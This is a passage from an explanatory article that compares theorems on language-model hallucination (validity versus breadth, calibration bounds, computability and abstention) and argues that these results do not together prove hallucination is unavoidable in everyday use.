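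*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that the algorithm achieves this by forming a chain of candidate languages that fit the data, each contained in the one before, and generating from a candidate far along the chain. Once the true language is in the chain, every later candidate is a subset of it. Strings from a later candidate are therefore valid, but the algorithm may never produce the rest of the language.

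For example, suppose the valid strings are either all the whole numbers or all except one. A model that always outputs the number after the largest one it has seen will eventually make no errors, because it will have moved past the exception. But it will never output any smaller number it has not seen. To cover every valid number, a model would have to determine whether a number absent from the data is invalid or has just not come up yet, and no finite amount of data settles this.

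Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that this conflict holds for most candidate lists of interest. If no algorithm can reliably work out which language on a list is the true one, then no model that writes one token at a time can achieve both validity and breadth as its training data grow, even if it can use a code interpreter.

Breadth here means that a model can produce every unseen valid string, however small its probability, and a model violates validity if it can produce even one invalid string. The "rates" in Kalavasis et al. measure how quickly the chance of ending up with a flawed model falls as the training set grows. They are not shares of false answers, because a model that produces an invalid string once in a trillion attempts counts as flawed, just like one that is always wrong.

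In the setting of Kalavasis and colleagues, a model has no separate response for abstaining, but it can always give up breadth. Their example is a model that outputs only "I am a language model" and so never hallucinates. Validity and breadth become compatible for any countable list of candidates if the training data also include invalid strings labelled as such. In the example with numbers, the exception would eventually appear with its label. The researchers suggest that feedback in post-training may help for the same reason.

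### Inevitability without calibration

Like Kalai and Vempala, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) measure hallucination as a share of what the model generates, but in *No Free Lunch* they assume nothing about calibration. They show that a learner that has seen only true statements may still choose a model that always hallucinates, even when its only other option is a model that never does.

The construction represents statements as points on a line from 0 to 1. The learner must choose between two models, one that generates points only from the lower half of the line and one that generates points only from the upper half. In one possible world, every point in the lower half is a fact, but only a finite set of scattered points in the upper half are facts. A second possible world is the mirror image. In both worlds, half of the training examples come from each half of the line and almost none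 repeat, so the learner cannot tell which world it is in. If it chooses the wrong model, everything that model generates is false. For any way of choosing, there is a world of this kind in which the learner chooses wrongly more than a third of the time.

The result thus gives a hallucination rate of 100%, but only for a world designed to make the learner fail, not for a typical world or typical user questions. The construction also has something in common with the calibration bound, since nearly every training example appears once and the monofact rate is close to 100%.

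A learner that is not restricted to two models can avoid hallucination by repeating its training data, but it then produces nothing new. Wu and colleagues also prove that such a learner can go beyond its data without hallucinating if it is built on the correct assumption that the facts follow a sufficiently simple pattern. Formally, the set of facts must belong to a class of finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class is. Their analysis does not include abstention.

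### Abstention and guaranteed coverage

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, counts only wrong definite answers to yes-or-no questions as hallucinations. In some domains, any program that must always answer yes or no will sometimes be wrong. This follows from work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s. Imamura asks how much of this limit remains if the program may abstain.

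His example is a formal theory of arithmetic, in which some statements have a proof, some have a refutation and some have neither. He shows that no program that always responds can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, whatever it does with the rest. If such a program existed, the statements it answers yes to would form a set containing every provable statement and no refutable one. A computer could check whether a statement is in this set by running the program, but logicians have known since the 1950s that no computer can do this for any such set.

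A program that never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a refutation. There must be infinitely many such statements, because if there were only finitely many, a programmer could add the missing answers by hand. But people may never ask about these statements, and Imamura says that his theorem does not estimate hallucination rates.

The limit arises because the program has to respond eventually. If it could run forever, it could search for a proof and a refutation at the same time and answer when it found one, but it would never stop on a statement that has neither. The limit also disappears in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with only addition, where a program can in principle answer every question correctly. Doing so may still take too long in practice, and Xu and colleagues list this kind of arithmetic among the tasks on which models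 will hallucinate.

### The results compared

| Result | Main assumptions | What it proves | Error rate | Effect of abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration bounds of 2023 and 2025 | A calibrated model and arbitrary facts | A minimum share of false statements | Yes | Can remove the errors, but makes the model miscalibrated |
| Xu and colleagues | A computable model that learns only from examples; the ground truth can be any computable function | For every model, some ground truth on which it errs | No | A model that never answers never hallucinates |
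| Suzuki and colleagues | For the positive result, unlimited training data without errors | Errors on infinitely many inputs, but with a probability as small as one likes | No minimum above zero | Avoids an error only if the ground truth accepts it |
| Kleinberg and Mullainathan | A growing stream of valid strings and a countable list of candidate languages | A model can eventually produce only valid new strings | No | Not modelled |
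| Kalavasis and colleagues | Random valid strings and candidates that no algorithm can tell apart reliably | No model achieves both validity and breadth | No | Not modelled, but a model can give up breadth |
| Wu and colleagues | A fixed set of models to choose from and a worst-case world | The learner may choose a model that always hallucinates | Only in the worst case | Not modelled |
| Imamura | A program that always responds, in a domain too complex for any program to settle | It cannot answer every provable or refutable statement without error | No | Prevents falsehoods but limits coverage |

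### Why the results cannot be added together

Suppose the calibration bound sets a minimum hallucination rate of 16% for some kind of fact. The theorem of Xu and colleagues does not raise that minimum at all. It shows that a model will err on some input, but turning this into an error rate requires knowing how often users enter that input, and the theorem contains no information about users. Xu and colleagues call their result more general than Kalai and Vempala's because it covers all computable models, but it proves much less about each model.

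The diagonal argument is also irrelevant to the calibration bound because it needs infinitely many inputs, and Kalai and Vempala's set of possible statements is finite. *Innovation*, for example, takes the set to be every sequence of words up to the maximum length a model can handle. A program can store the correct output for each input in a finite set, so every function on that set is computable.

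Each theorem also allows a different way to avoid falsehoods, and a single system can use several of them. Kalai and colleagues' program with a database and a calculator can avoid all falsehoods without contradicting any of these results, because it is miscalibrated, has little breadth and leaves most questions unanswered. Combining the theorems therefore does not prove that every language model must state falsehoods.

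### Three claims of inevitability

A 2025 news feature in *Nature* by the journalist Nicola Jones said that hallucinations "can't be stopped". According to Suzuki and colleagues, this claim was based on computability results, namely the theorem of Xu and colleagues and a related one by Banerjee and colleagues that uses the halting problem. The claim is fair if it means that no model can answer every conceivable question correctly, but the results don't show that the errors people meet in everyday use can never be eliminated, since those errors involve a limited range of questions.

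*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, relies on the same theorem by Xu and colleagues. It concludes that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination rather than eliminate it, and that they need outside help such as retrieval and human oversight. The theorem doesn't establish this advice, though it is reasonable for many products. The theorem is about learning every computable function, and a developer who wants a chatbot that never misquotes a company's price list doesn't need it to do that.

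The survey also repeats a corollary that models cannot prevent themselves from hallucinating, and uses it to argue that methods such as step-by-step reasoning cannot fully eliminate the problem. The corollary shows only that no model can succeed under every possible ground truth. Reasoning might still remove all errors on a particular task, and Xu and colleagues accept that prompting can work for specific tasks.

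Mohsin and colleagues go further, claiming that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible" and combining computability and statistical results to argue that hallucination is intrinsic to language models. One of their theorems concerns the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever finish running. They prove that any model must get infinitely many cases wrong. But the model in the theorem can output only 0 or 1, so it cannot abstain. They recognise that a real model could refuse to answer, which they say "reveals incompleteness". A refusal leaves the user without an answer, but it is not a hallucination.

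They also argue that the result matters in practice because people ask chatbots whether a loop in their code will terminate. No program can answer this for all code, but many ordinary loops are easy to check. Undecidability does not imply that a model will be wrong about the loops people typically ask about.

The proof by Xu and colleagues is the one to cite for the claim that every model errs infinitely often. The version printed by Mohsin and colleagues is meant to contradict each model on infinitely many inputs, but it assigns input k to model k mod (k + 1). This is always model k, so the proof contradicts each model only once.

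### The best case for "inevitable"

Hallucination is inevitable for a system that has to give a definite answer to every question. Xu and colleagues limit their practical conclusion to models used as "general problem solvers", and say it applies only to useful models, which must eventually answer some questions outside their training data. On this reading, they describe a conflict between being useful on everything and never being wrong.

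Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question. We can write a program that queries the model for what the program will print, then prints something else. Anyone can find the correct answer by running the program, but any definite prediction by the model is false. More training cannot help, because the program will query the new model and again print something other than its prediction.

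Abstention only partly removes the conflict. The model can avoid a falsehood by saying that it cannot predict the output, but then it fails to answer a question that has an answer. Imamura's theorem shows that in some domains, every program that is never wrong must leave infinitely many such questions unanswered. No amount of data or computing power can therefore produce a chatbot that answers every question correctly.

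This limit applies to every computer program, including a database whose entries people have checked by hand. It therefore cannot explain why a chatbot invents birthdays while the database does not. The calibration bound offers an explanation, because it depends on the fact that the chatbot, unlike the database, began as a model trained to imitate text.
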